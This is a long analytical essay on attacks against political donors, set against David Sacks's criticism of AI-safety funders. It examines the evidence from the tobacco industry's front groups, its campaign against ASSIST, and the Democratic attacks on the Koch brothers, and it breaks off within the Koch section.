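# Attacks on Political Donors: What the Koch, Soros, Bloomberg and Tobacco Fights Suggest for AI Policy

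## What an attack on donors claims, and how to tell whether it worked

A donor attack is an argument against a political cause based on who funds it rather than what it proposes. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made one in November 2025. He wrote on X that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires had spent $1 billion persuading them to. ("Doomer" is a dismissive label for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.) Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict AI rules or a halt to development. She traces much of the groups' money to a few donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation.

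The charge is much older than the AI debate. Health campaigners made it against the cigarette companies, Democrats against the Koch brothers, gun-rights groups and soda makers against Michael Bloomberg, and Republicans against George Soros. Those fights ran for years and left polls, court rulings, election returns and a record of which allies stayed. They are probably the best guide to what the attack on AI donors can do before and after the November 2026 midterms.

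### The donors

The big American cigarette makers, including Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds, funded research bodies and seemingly independent groups that disputed the harms of smoking. They sold the product that smoking laws would restrict.

Charles and David Koch controlled Koch Industries, a Kansas conglomerate in oil refining, chemicals and paper. They built a network of libertarian and conservative groups, the best known of which is Americans for Prosperity. David died in 2019.

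Michael Bloomberg made his fortune selling financial data and was mayor of New York from 2002 to 2013. He has funded campaigns for gun control and taxes on sugary drinks, and against flavoured vapes, many of them far from New York.

George Soros is a Hungarian-born American investor whose Open Society Foundations fund civil-rights and democracy groups in many countries. He has also given heavily to Democratic campaigns and to candidates for local prosecutor in the United States.

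Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which Weiss-Blatt ranks as by far the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Her list also includes Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was a large EA donor until his crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. The $1 billion is her estimate of what these donors have spent on studying or reducing the risk, so it includes technical research as well as advocacy.

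### Four claims inside one attack

"Billionaires are paying for this" can mean at least four things, and campaigners with evidence for one often talk as if it proved the others too.

The simplest claim is that the donor profits from the policy. Checking it requires knowing what the donor owns, how the policy would change its value, and whether the change is large enough to matter to someone that rich. The claim is clearly true of cigarette companies. It is probably false of a philanthropist who funds a campaign to tax soda, unless he has a stake in something that competes with soda. Anthropic, the AI developer that has given $20 million to a group campaigning for AI safeguards, is a harder case. It sells the product that the rules would govern, which would normally count against the claim, but a critic could argue that a well-funded company can bear the cost of compliance better than its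 smaller rivals. The critic would have to show what the particular rules would cost each firm.

The test applies to accusers too. In late 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks had helped shape policies that benefit his Silicon Valley friends and many of his own technology investments. NonZero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)* called this obviously true but noted that the Times had not accused him of anything illegal. Sacks dismissed the Times article as a "nothing burger".

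A list of grants doesn't show that a donor controls a group, because a foundation may simply pick groups that already agree with it. Evidence of control has to come from conduct, such as grant terms that dictate a conclusion, a funder's edits to a report, board seats, or a change of position soon after a change of donor. Internal documents are the best evidence, and they usually come out only through lawsuits or leaks. If they show that a hidden sponsor set the purpose of an organisation that presented itself as independent, the organisation was a front group. Weiss-Blatt calls the AI risk groups a top-down movement, but that can't be settled from a map of grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the network is more fragmented than that, and Roytburg points out that the groups on the map share a vocabulary without necessarily coordinating.

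A third charge is that the public support is fake. Paid activity made to look spontaneous is called astroturf, and proof of it would be something like forged letters, paid "volunteers" or an empty membership list. Advertising that amplifies an existing worry is different, though the line is blurry, since nearly every mass movement has had rich patrons. One useful check is whether the public holds the opinion the donors paid to promote. Adelstein says that on AI it mostly does not, because people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs while the billionaires talk about human extinction. If he is right, the donors are unlikely to have created most of the distrust, though they may have helped spread it.

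Another claim is that the donor is an outsider, such as a New Yorker in a Colorado election or a foreign-born financier. This is the easiest of the four claims to establish, since an address is enough, but it has the least to do with whether the policy is good. It bears on who should decide, because voters may reasonably want local people to settle local questions, whatever they think of the proposal. The charge can also carry prejudice. Soros is Jewish and survived the Nazi occupation of Hungary, and attacks on him as a rootless puppet-master have often drawn on antisemitic tropes.

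### Testimony and argument

Introductory logic books tend to teach that these claims, even when true, don't count against the cause at all. They class the inference as a fallacy, the circumstantial *ad hominem*, which rejects a position because the person who holds it stands to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose own studies show that their pollution is within the law, where the studies may be sound even though they serve the owners' interests.

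*Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006) defends people who make such attacks, arguing that they rarely mean that bias proves a position wrong. In one of its cases, a Canadian government climate scientist showed an audience a slide in 2005 saying that people with much to lose from new policies backed almost all the criticism of climate predictions. When asked, he agreed that he had meant it as a warning to read the critics carefully. On this view, an allegation of bias is a good reason for closer scrutiny and a mistake only when offered as proof. In *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, Woods similarly argues that the attack raises a doubt about the speaker's good faith and is not an error so long as the doubt stays provisional.

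Whether a funder's interest should count against a cause depends on whether the cause is offering testimony or an argument. Listeners take testimony on the speaker's word because they can't check it or don't have time to, so the funder's interest is a good reason to discount it. An argument gives them premises they can test themselves, and the funder's interest is no reason to doubt a premise that anyone can look up.

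In an example from the 2006 paper, the actress Brigitte Bardot appealed to Canada to end its seal hunt. A Fur Council executive wrote to a newspaper about her convictions for inciting hatred, and another reader replied, hinting that the executive was protecting his industry's profits. Bardot had relied on her fame and given hardly any reasons, so her character was a fair subject. The executive's motives were too, since he was paid to represent the trade she was attacking, but neither her character nor his motives settled whether the hunt should continue.

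Figures from medicine give some idea of how much to discount funded research. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* cites a 2012 review of 48 studies by Cochrane, a network that pools medical research. The review found that industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely as independently funded research to report a favourable result. So if 50 of every 100 independent trials were favourable, about 66 of every 100 industry trials would be. Even if the money caused that whole gap, roughly three-quarters of the favourable industry results would have been favourable anyway. The two groups did not differ on other measures of quality, such as risk of bias, and the gap probably came partly from conclusions that went further than the data. A 2017 update covering 75 studies and more than 8,000 trials found similar results, according to *Epistemic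 Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

How far to discount a claim because of its funding varies by field. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* found that research on common drinks paid for entirely by industry was about four to eight times as likely to favour the sponsor's interests as research with no industry funding. In surgery, only five of eleven studies found any link between funding and results. These figures all come from published science, where papers describe their methods and referees review them. Political advocacy has neither safeguard, so the discount there should probably be at least as large.

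Adelstein replied to Sacks that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He is right about arguments, but his reply is weaker when people rely on testimony, as they do in much of the AI debate. Voters cannot run a laboratory's safety tests, so they have to trust someone's account of them, and it is reasonable to ask who pays that person, whichever side they are on. Sacks, however, claimed that money had caused the public's distrust. Supporting that claim requires evidence about how people formed their opinions.

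### How the money reaches politics

Which donors come under attack depends partly on whom the public can see, which depends on the legal form the money takes. The table below lists the vehicles American donors mostly use. Its tax rules come from *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2025), a guide for Congress, and its numbers are sections of the tax code.

| Vehicle | Elections of candidates | Legislation and ballot measures | Donors' names |
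|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation, a 501(c)(3) | Nothing | In general, a 20% tax on any lobbying spending | Public |
| Public charity, also a 501(c)(3) | Nothing | Some, if it is not a substantial part of the work | Known to the tax authority, not to the public |
| 501(c)(4) "social welfare" group | Some, if it is not the primary activity | No limit, if it serves the group's purpose | Not public |
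| Super PAC | No limit on independent spending; no gifts to candidates | Not its purpose | Public |
| Ballot-measure committee | Nothing | No limit | Depends on state law |

In a ballot measure, citizens vote directly on a law. Federal tax rules treat the measure as legislation, so a charity that campaigns for it is lobbying, not electioneering. Ballot campaigns have also been open to unlimited money for longer than candidate elections. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that corporations may spend on them, and in 1981 it struck down a limit that Berkeley, California, had put on gifts to ballot committees. These rules are a large part of why rich donors with a single cause like ballot measures.

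Super PACs came from two court rulings in 2010, though people often credit only the first. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, decided on 21 January, the Supreme Court let corporations spend their own funds on advertisements for or against a candidate, so long as they acted independently of the campaign (FEC, 2010). Corporations still could not give to candidates, and the Court upheld the disclosure rules. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court let people pool unlimited sums for independent political advertising, which made super PACs possible (Institute for Free Speech, *What You Need To Know About SpeechNow*, 2017). Until then nobody could give such a committee more than $5,000 a year, although rich individuals could already spend as much as they liked on their own advertisements.

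So billionaires could spend before the rulings of 2010, but the rulings let them give any sum to a professional organisation with a bland name. In 2008, a trial judge who declined to lift the $5,000 limit warned that wealthy donors could hide behind "dubious and misleading names", according to the FEC (2008).

A super PAC must name its donors, but one of those donors can be a 501(c)(4), which need not name its own. This is the usual route for "dark money". Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculates that Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safeguards, has passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from people it will not identify. Anthropic gave the same group $20 million on the condition that none of it influence federal elections. The main industry super PAC, Leading the Future, names all its donors, but it also funds its own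 501(c)(4), which does not. Donors who stay anonymous to avoid being attacked by name can still be accused of hiding something.

### Discrediting, hardening and four ways to measure them

An attack on a donor can succeed by discrediting a cause, which here means reducing its support among people with no settled view, or among the allies, officials and sponsors it depends on. Or it can merely harden opinion, with the donor's supporters and opponents moving further apart while average support barely changes.

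Suppose 100 voters rate a bill from 0 to 100. Forty like it and rate it 70, forty dislike it and rate it 30, and twenty have hardly thought about it and rate it 50, so the average is 50. Opponents then spend a summer running ads about the bill's billionaire backer. With hardening, the first group moves to 80 and the second to 20, so the average is still 50 but the gap between the camps grows from 40 points to 60. With discrediting, the two camps stay put and the undecided twenty drop to 25. The average falls only to 45, but those twenty people decide a close vote. An attack can do both, or it can do neither if few people have heard of the donor.

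Four measures apply to each of the fights.

1. Opinion among people without a settled view. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers name the funder to some people at random and not to others. Polls of the donor's own popularity say much less, because a voter can dislike Soros and still want what he pays for. Name recognition, the share of people who have heard of the donor, puts a ceiling on any effect.
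2. The conduct of allies and sponsors: companies that leave a coalition, politicians who return a gift, officials who stop taking meetings. A cause can collapse this way without any movement in the polls.
3. Election and policy results, meaning whether the candidates won and the laws passed.
4. Legal limits on the money, such as disclosure rules, investigations and bans on a type of funding. A governing party can impose these on a donor it dislikes even if no voter has changed his mind. Donors can win here too. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors, in a case that a foundation from the Koch network had helped to bring.

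Election results are the easiest of these to find but also the easiest to misread. A measure whose backer came under attack may lose because the economy was bad, because the other side spent more or because voters disliked the measure. Inferring a cause from the order of events is a fallacy called *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a fall in unemployment that follows the repeal of a gasoline tax. Donors also choose races they think they can win, and opponents may turn on the donor when the policy is too popular to attack, so a donor could keep winning even if every attack cost him votes. Isolating an attack's effect requires comparing similar places where it did and did not run, comparing polls from before and after it, or running an experiment.

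## Tobacco, 1980s to 2006: exposing industry money, and the industry's attack on health funders

In the tobacco fight, each side attacked the other's funding and obtained thousands of pages of the other's internal papers. Health campaigners showed that cigarette companies had secretly paid for groups that looked independent, which helped ruin the industry's standing with courts, scientific journals and many officials. The companies accused health departments of spending tax money on illegal lobbying. Investigators found only minor breaches and the health programmes continued, but the accusations took up a lot of staff time and made staff more cautious.

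### Groups with a hidden sponsor

In 1954, soon after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the executives that they would do better to fund science than to shun it. Grants could amplify scientists who doubted the link and keep a controversy going, which would reassure smokers. The companies announced their sponsorship in newspaper advertisements but hid the Council's purpose.

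Later groups hid the sponsor as well. In 1993 Philip Morris and the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller set up the National Smokers Alliance, which presented itself as a membership organisation for smokers' rights. The same year, soon after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, Philip Morris had another firm create The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. *Constructing “Sound Science” and “Good Epidemiology”* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) found that Philip Morris's "sound science" programme recruited other industries and took up other issues to obscure the company's role.

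R.J. Reynolds did much the same with Get Government Off Our Back, a coalition it created in 1994 to fight federal regulation of tobacco. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) uses the company's own papers to show that secrecy helped the group win support from the public and legislators. Both companies also had ties to think tanks and advocacy groups with wider interests. *Our Reach Is Wide by Any Corporate Standard* (Tesler and Malone, 2010) traces how these ties helped defeat President Clinton's health plan.

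The companies had a practical reason to hide their involvement. In November 1992 Kurt Malmgren of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, complained in a memo that opponents at local hearings constantly claimed that only the out-of-state tobacco industry was against an ordinance. He proposed hiring local coordinators to find restaurant owners, retailers, hoteliers and union leaders and encourage them to testify and write to the press. Many of these people probably did object to smoking bans, so it is hard to say how much of this opposition was astroturf. But the memo is good evidence that the industry thought the donor attack was hurting it.

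### The documents and the 2006 judgment

Campaigners had suspected most of this for years but could not prove it. In the 1990s American states sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and the courts made the companies hand over internal memos, budgets and letters. The Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, which ended most of the states' lawsuits, dissolved the Tobacco Institute and required the companies to keep the papers on public websites for ten years. The University of California, San Francisco, has since built a permanent archive of them.

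Internal tobacco industry documents record who founded a group, what its sponsor wanted from it and how the sponsor planned to stay hidden. Apollonio and Bero argue that such documents make it possible to tell front groups from groups that represent real public interests.

The Justice Department also sued the companies, along with the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, under the federal racketeering law, which Congress wrote with organised crime in mind. In August 2006 a federal judge ruled against the industry in a 1,682-page opinion that drew heavily on the released papers and identified 145 acts of racketeering (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022, *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts*). She found that the companies would probably go on committing fraud "indefinitely into the future". Funding research or a lobby group is legal in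 itself. The offence was a long scheme to deceive the public about smoking, in which the funded groups took part.

The companies appealed the judgment for 11 years and did not begin publishing the corrective statements the court had ordered until November 2017. Rotman and her co-authors, who work for two campaign groups, report that the companies still cultivate front groups in state capitals.

Exposure had a greater effect on the industry's relations with other institutions. PLoS Medicine's editors announced in *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* (2010) that they would no longer consider any study that a tobacco company had supported, even in part. The rule excludes these studies whatever their quality, which goes well beyond the partial discount that the evidence on drug research would justify. Health bodies later shunned the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World too, although Philip Morris International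 funded it openly.

The industry had little popularity left to lose, but exposure made the companies much harder to ignore. According to a 1992 Philip Morris document quoted by Rotman and colleagues, public opinion mattered only so far as it affected the government: "we will never be liked and what we want is to be ignored".

### Advertising against the industry

Health campaigners began to run advertisements about the companies' conduct well before the documents came out. In 1988 Californians voted to raise the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and spend part of the proceeds on health education. One of the state's first television advertisements, in 1990, showed actors as tobacco executives in a smoke-filled boardroom discussing how to replace the customers who had quit or died. It focused on the companies' motive and included little new information about disease.

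The national "truth" campaign, launched in early 2000, took the same approach with teenagers. The American Legacy Foundation, which the 1998 settlement had created with the companies' money, sponsored the campaign. In one advertisement, young people laid out 1,200 body bags in front of a tobacco company's headquarters. The settlement forbade the foundation to vilify the companies, and the cigarette maker Lorillard accused it of doing so. Delaware's Supreme Court sided with the foundation in 2006.

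The best-known evidence that the campaign worked comes from Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a Dose—Response Relationship Between “truth” Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking*. They used Monitoring the Future, a survey each spring of about 50,000 American students in the eighth, tenth and twelfth grades. They compared smoking trends before and after the launch, and tested whether smoking fell faster where the campaign had run more advertising. The second test helps separate the campaign's effect from that of nationwide changes, such as a rise in cigarette prices, which would affect heavily and lightly covered areas alike.

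Smoking fell faster where there was more advertising. Nationally, the share of students who smoked fell by 3.2% a year before the launch and 6.8% a year after it, according to CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department site that reviews evaluations. Gottlieb (2005), in *US campaign contributes to 7% fall in smoking among teenagers*, reported that youth smoking dropped by about seven percentage points in the two years after the launch, and that the study attributed 22% of that drop to the campaign, or about one and a half students in every hundred. That is a large effect for an advertising campaign, but more than three-quarters of the decline had other causes.

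The study has several weaknesses. Nobody assigned the advertising at random, so areas that got more of it may have differed in other ways that also reduced smoking. Smoking was already falling before 2000. Co-author Cheryl Healton was president of the foundation that paid for the campaign, which is a reason to read the study as closely as one by a drug company.

The result is also weaker evidence about donor attacks than it first seems. The body bags accused a company and showed the toll of its product in the same picture, so the survey cannot show which message persuaded anyone. The campaign targeted the industry's whole conduct, of which its secret funding was only one part.

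Later research supports a short-term effect. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) followed young people over time and found that those who remembered "truth" were less likely to start smoking. Teenagers who already dislike smoking may remember advertisements against it better, however. Those who remembered an industry-sponsored campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", became more likely to say they intended to smoke soon, though not measurably more likely to start. But *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* found no sign that exposure to the campaigns in the last year of school affected whether people had started smoking by 19 or 20.

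Florida began its own "truth" campaign in 1998. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) surveyed about 1,800 young people at a time and found that smoking was still falling in 2004, after the campaign ended, but had risen significantly among those aged 16 and over by 2006. Exposing the industry, at least through advertising, therefore seems to need repeating, perhaps because each year brings teenagers who never saw the earlier ads.

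### The attack on ASSIST

The companies' main target among the funders of tobacco control was the American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST). The National Cancer Institute, a federal agency, launched it in October 1991 with the American Cancer Society. ASSIST paid health departments in 17 states to build local coalitions, which pressed for smoke-free workplaces, higher tobacco taxes and limits on advertising and on sales to minors. The government planned to spend about $115 million on it over seven years, and the cancer society another $25 million to $30 million.

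*Tobacco Industry Challenge to ASSIST*, by White, Bero and colleagues, is the source of much of what is known about the industry's response. Its first half analyses 166 strategy documents from the released company papers, and its second half gives the ASSIST staff's account. Within three days of ASSIST's announcement, Tobacco Institute staff were planning requests for the programme's records and contacting members of Congress. Their central message was that taxpayers were paying for illegal lobbying.

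In August 1992 three US senators, Malcolm Wallop, Orrin Hatch and Mitch McConnell, wrote to the health secretary that when the federal government finances one side of a policy debate, there is no longer a debate. Much of the letter matched, almost word for word, a memo that R.J. Reynolds's parent company had faxed in March. The senators' principle is a serious one, and it isn't wrong just because a cigarette company drafted it. Whether ASSIST staff were breaking the law was a separate question that needed evidence.

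For most of the programme's life, the law allowed its staff to do some lobbying with federal money. They could not use it to lobby Congress, but at first they could use it to lobby state and local governments. In 1994 the Tobacco Institute got Congress to extend the ban to local lobbying by federal contractors, but then learned that the new rule did not cover contracts already signed. The rule applied to ASSIST only from October 1998, when the programme received its final one-year extension. A separate ban on lobbying state legislatures with federal money took effect in October 1996.

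To find violations, the companies and their allies used freedom-of-information laws, which require public agencies to release records. All 17 states received at least one request from a firm working for Philip Morris. The files also helped the companies plan. Thomas Briant, a Minneapolis lawyer who reported to the Tobacco Institute, wrote that they were "like a road map" because they listed which cities the coalitions would approach and when.

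The table shows what came of the main complaints.

| Where | Complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal inspector general, 1997 | Lobbying with ASSIST money | Cleared six of the eight activities reviewed, kept one under review and objected to one $1,470 advertisement, which the cancer institute's auditors later accepted |
| Minnesota ethics board, by 1996 | 16 complaints of unregistered lobbying | The board dismissed 15 |
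| Washington State, 1995 to 1999 | Improper use of public funds for lobbying, in 425 pages | The health department paid $2,500 for failing to report its funding of four programmes |
| Colorado, 1994 to 1995 | Five legal actions over records and a tobacco tax campaign | The industry won access to a coalition's files; officials found three minor breaches by the health department and some unreported contributions worth under $100; the other two actions failed |

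The Washington complaint was filed in the name of a man who owned a few tobacco shops near Seattle. Newspapers soon reported that the Tobacco Institute was paying his legal fees. Bob Kahn, a public relations consultant, had drafted answers for the press conference and sent them to the institute for review. He wrote, "My intent is to suggest abuse without actually claiming it."

### Colorado and SmokeLess States

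The industry also put pressure on private funders. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health philanthropy, ran a grant programme called SmokeLess States. In 1994 a Colorado coalition applied to it for money to run a public education campaign that autumn, before a November vote on raising the state's cigarette tax from 20 to 70 cents a pack. The coalition had long kept its files in the state health department's offices, so the Tobacco Institute's lawyers argued that the files, which included the grant application, were public records, and a court agreed.

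On 12 July a Washington law firm wrote to the foundation that the timing of the planned campaign was "no coincidence" and that the grant could have tax consequences. The threat had some basis, because there is a tax on private foundations that lobby. A few days later a Colorado lawyer warned the state's main media outlets and advertising firms that they might never recover what they spent on the coalition's advertising. The letters could hurt the campaign without changing any voter's mind, because it would lose its money if the foundation was scared off, or its airtime if the broadcasters were.

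The tax lost by 60% to 40%, a year and a half after a spring 1993 poll had found 72% of voters in favour. Walter "Snip" Young, who directed ASSIST in Colorado and was a defendant in the lawsuits, blames the legal attacks in part. He also says the campaign was short of money and the industry spent more than $5 million against the measure, mostly on television and radio. The legal attacks may have mattered a good deal, but we can't tell how much from the vote, because early support for ballot measures often fades once opponents start to advertise.

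The industry ran its advertisements under the name Citizens Against Tax Abuse and Government Waste, a group its political committee had formed. It accused public servants of misusing money while hiding where the campaign's money came from.

### What it cost the programmes

The clearest burden was on staff time. Washington State's health department spent 360 hours supplying more than 5,000 pages. Massachusetts hired a half-time lawyer to deal with the requests. Colorado released more than 6,000 pages, then prepared about 5,000 more for a second request, but nobody collected them. Young thinks the second request was meant only to waste time. The requests were cheap for the Tobacco Institute. In 1995 one of its executives proposed a budget of $135,000 for further research on ASSIST, using money left over from the Colorado campaign.

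The attacks probably did more harm by making health groups cautious. The lobbying rules were complicated and kept changing, and some staff gave up work that the law allowed because they were afraid of breaking it. In 1995 a Tobacco Institute official reported that the Washington coalition had decided not to contact state legislators directly while they were in session. In Minnesota, Briant's telephone survey found that ASSIST groups were approaching fewer cities than their grants required, and he thought his requests might have had a "chilling effect". *Public Health under Attack* (White and Bero, 2004) uses the same phrase for the overall result, but also reports that industry executives were sometimes frustrated in their efforts.

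There is no good estimate of how many laws failed to pass because of the industry's efforts. White and colleagues say they did not set out to show that these efforts caused ASSIST's results. Much of the other evidence is testimony from people who were under attack. For *Tobacco industry allegations of "illegal lobbying" and state tobacco control* (2001), Bialous, Fox and Glantz interviewed the project managers in all 17 states about the effects they perceived.

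In *Development of a model of the tobacco industry's interference with tobacco control*, Trochim, Stillman and colleagues asked 34 experts who had faced the industry's resistance or studied it to list, sort and rate its tactics, and grouped the answers into eight clusters. The results show what the experts thought important, but don't measure the hours or laws lost. The study suggests that the industry's tactics progress as a health programme grows more successful. If so, a programme under heavy attack may be succeeding, and a simple comparison of attacked and unattacked programmes would understate the damage.

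The attack also lost force over time. The states began to share what they had learned about records requests and coordinate their replies, and Maine was prepared when the industry targeted it. In New York, health advocates accused Philip Morris of illegal lobbying and won. Some coalitions struggled to keep their partners, but some advocates became more committed. ASSIST ran for eight years, a year longer than planned, and then became part of a permanent programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

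### Why exposure worked in one direction

Concealment explains a lot of the difference. The companies hid sponsorship almost everywhere, whereas the health secretary had announced ASSIST at a press conference. With no hidden sponsor to reveal, the industry had to argue about how the money was spent. It got its best results where public and private work were hard to tell apart, as with the coalition files in the Colorado health department.

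The companies also had a far stronger profit motive than the county health workers whose salaries ASSIST paid. The companies knew their profit motive was a weakness, and one of the messages they planned to spread about ASSIST was that health professionals, charities and academics were greedy. A critic could fairly ask whether ASSIST's contractors had helped to choose themselves, as a report for the Tobacco Institute alleged in Washington State.

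Each side had the other's documents, and the difference in what they contained settled the matter. The ASSIST files showed health workers planning to pass local smoking laws, which was roughly the programme's purpose. The company files showed people hiding their involvement. In 1993 Philip Morris was quietly sending material to James Bennett, an economist co-writing *CancerScam*, a book that attacked the American Cancer Society and ASSIST. An executive told a colleague to shred any cover note and avoid using a company return address. White and colleagues found no document showing that Philip Morris had recruited the book's authors, but the company's files held drafts from four years before publication, and a proposed budget for 1994 set aside $50,000 to publicise it.

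The harm was also well established by the 1990s, as the Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Exposing the industry's money explained why people had heard so much doubt about the danger, and did not have to persuade them that it was real.

One industry's history can't show which of these conditions were necessary, but the timing gives some clues. In 1994 the companies' profit motive was obvious and the harm was established, yet the Colorado tax lost and Get Government Off Our Back was gaining support among legislators. That suggests a known motive and a known harm are not enough while the sponsor stays hidden. But the tax may also have lost because voters often dislike new taxes and the industry heavily outspent its opponents.

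The record may also be lopsided. According to a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, examples of industry manipulation may be more common partly because lawsuits made industry documents public. Freedom-of-information laws gave access to health departments' files, but not to a private foundation's internal papers. California's tobacco research programme, which was not neutral, paid for White and Bero's document analysis, the main research on the attack against ASSIST. Anyone can check their quotations in a public archive, so the funding is a better reason to question what they selected than to question their facts.

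### Taxes, smoke-free laws and litigation

Exposing the industry probably did not cause most of the fall in smoking. The Farrelly study leaves about 78% of the drop among students to other causes. Cigarettes had become much more expensive after the 1998 settlement because the companies passed its cost on to smokers, and indoor smoking bans were also spreading. The National Cancer Institute's evaluators had trouble isolating even the effect of ASSIST, because the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the CDC were running their own state programmes at the same time.

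Evidence from inside the industry also supports this explanation. In June 1992 Susan Stuntz, a senior vice president of the Tobacco Institute, prepared a speech for its executive committee. She wrote that California's anti-smoking advertising was a smaller problem for the industry than an anti-smoking organisation there that reached down to the local level. She may have been making a case for a larger budget, but she had no reason to play down the advertisements if they were doing serious damage.

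Local laws were also spreading before most of the documents came out. By the end of 1995, 1,006 communities had adopted tobacco-control measures. The companies' preferred response was preemption, a state law that stops cities from passing stricter rules, and 29 states had one. In 1996 legislators introduced 26 more such bills in 19 states, but only two of those states passed them. Many legislators were therefore resisting the industry two years before the settlement opened the companies' files to the public.

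Litigation is harder to separate from exposure, because each contributed to the other. The states' lawsuits produced the documents, and the settlement that followed raised cigarette prices and paid for the "truth" campaign. The racketeering case then relied on the documents. Changes in prices, laws and advertising came within a few years of one another and of the revelations, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

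## The Koch brothers, 2010 to 2019: a campaign most voters did not notice

Senate Democrats spent much of 2014 attacking Charles and David Koch, but that October nearly half of American voters still did not know who the brothers were. The party lost the Senate three weeks later. Two campaigns with far smaller audiences achieved more. One targeted companies funding a conservative group that writes model laws, and the other targeted universities that took Koch gifts.

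### From a magazine profile to the Senate floor

Jane Mayer profiled the brothers in "Covert Operations", published in the New Yorker in August 2010. She reported that they had quietly given more than $100 million to right-wing causes, according to a Democracy Now! news summary titled *The New Yorker*. The Week's *The billionaire Koch brothers* adds from her article that the family's three main foundations gave money to 34 political and policy organisations in 2008, many of them sceptical about global warming, and that one of Mayer's sources thought the brothers "micromanaged" Americans for Prosperity.

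Within days The Washington Times (2010) objected that nothing about this was covert. Each side was partly right, because private foundations must publish their grants, so anyone could look up the 34 recipients, but Americans for Prosperity was a 501(c)(4) and did not have to name its donors publicly.

The claim of control was harder to prove. In 2011 a blogger telephoned Scott Walker, the Republican governor of Wisconsin, pretended to be David Koch and recorded the call. The 20-minute conversation revealed little more than that Walker had never spoken to either brother, according to The Daily Beast's *The Democrats' Dumb Koch Strategy* (2014).

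Harry Reid, the Nevada Democrat who led the Senate majority, had resented the Koch brothers since 2010, when Americans for Prosperity attacked Democrats over health care and clean energy while he was fighting to keep his own seat. By early 2014 the Koch groups had spent more than $30 million in the closest congressional races, much of it on advertisements against President Obama's health insurance law. In February Reid told the Senate that the brothers were "about as un-American as anyone that I can imagine" (Las Vegas Sun, 2014). On 4 March he said that Senate Republicans were "addicted to Koch", a pun on the name's pronunciation, "coke".

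The Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, which raises money for the party's Senate candidates, put up a website on the same theme, according to Mother Jones (2014). By the election, Reid had attacked the brothers at least 250 times in roughly 22 speeches, according to a hostile opinion piece in the Washington Examiner.

Some of the attacks were about profit. Reid said that the brothers could earn tens of millions of dollars from the proposed Keystone XL oil pipeline. They denied it, and the Las Vegas Sun said nobody had independently confirmed the claim. Other attacks portrayed the brothers as outsiders. In Alaska, an advertisement supporting the Democratic senator, Mark Begich, accused "Lower 48 billionaires" of shutting down a Koch-owned refinery, which had laid off 80 workers. In Louisiana, a Democratic super PAC with ties to Reid warned of "out-of-state billionaires" without naming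 the Kochs.

The Kochs' allies answered that Reid was attacking private citizens for taking part in politics. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, asked why Reid never mentioned Tom Steyer, a Democratic billionaire whose group NextGen planned to spend $100 million on climate change that year. The question was fair, and one of Reid's own allies ran a nonprofit that did not disclose its donors either.

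### What Democrats wanted from it

A party operative quoted by Salon (2014) called the brothers a "rallying cry for the Democratic base" and a "touchstone" for independents who judge politicians by their funders. Rallying the base is useful in a midterm, when far fewer people vote than in a presidential year. Weigel (2014), in *The Koch Brothers*, put likely turnout at about 40% of registered voters and argued that Democrats would use anything that scared or angered their own side into voting. On that view, it hardly mattered whether most Americans had heard of the Kochs.

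The attack also raised money. Reid's fundraising letter about the brothers went to 800,000 prospective donors in the first week of March, according to Talking Points Memo.

Finally, the Kochs were meant to stand for the rich in general. Justin Barasky, a spokesman for the Senate campaign committee, told the Washington Examiner that the aim was to make Republican candidates answer for positions that suited billionaires and hurt the middle class, and had never been to make the brothers better known.

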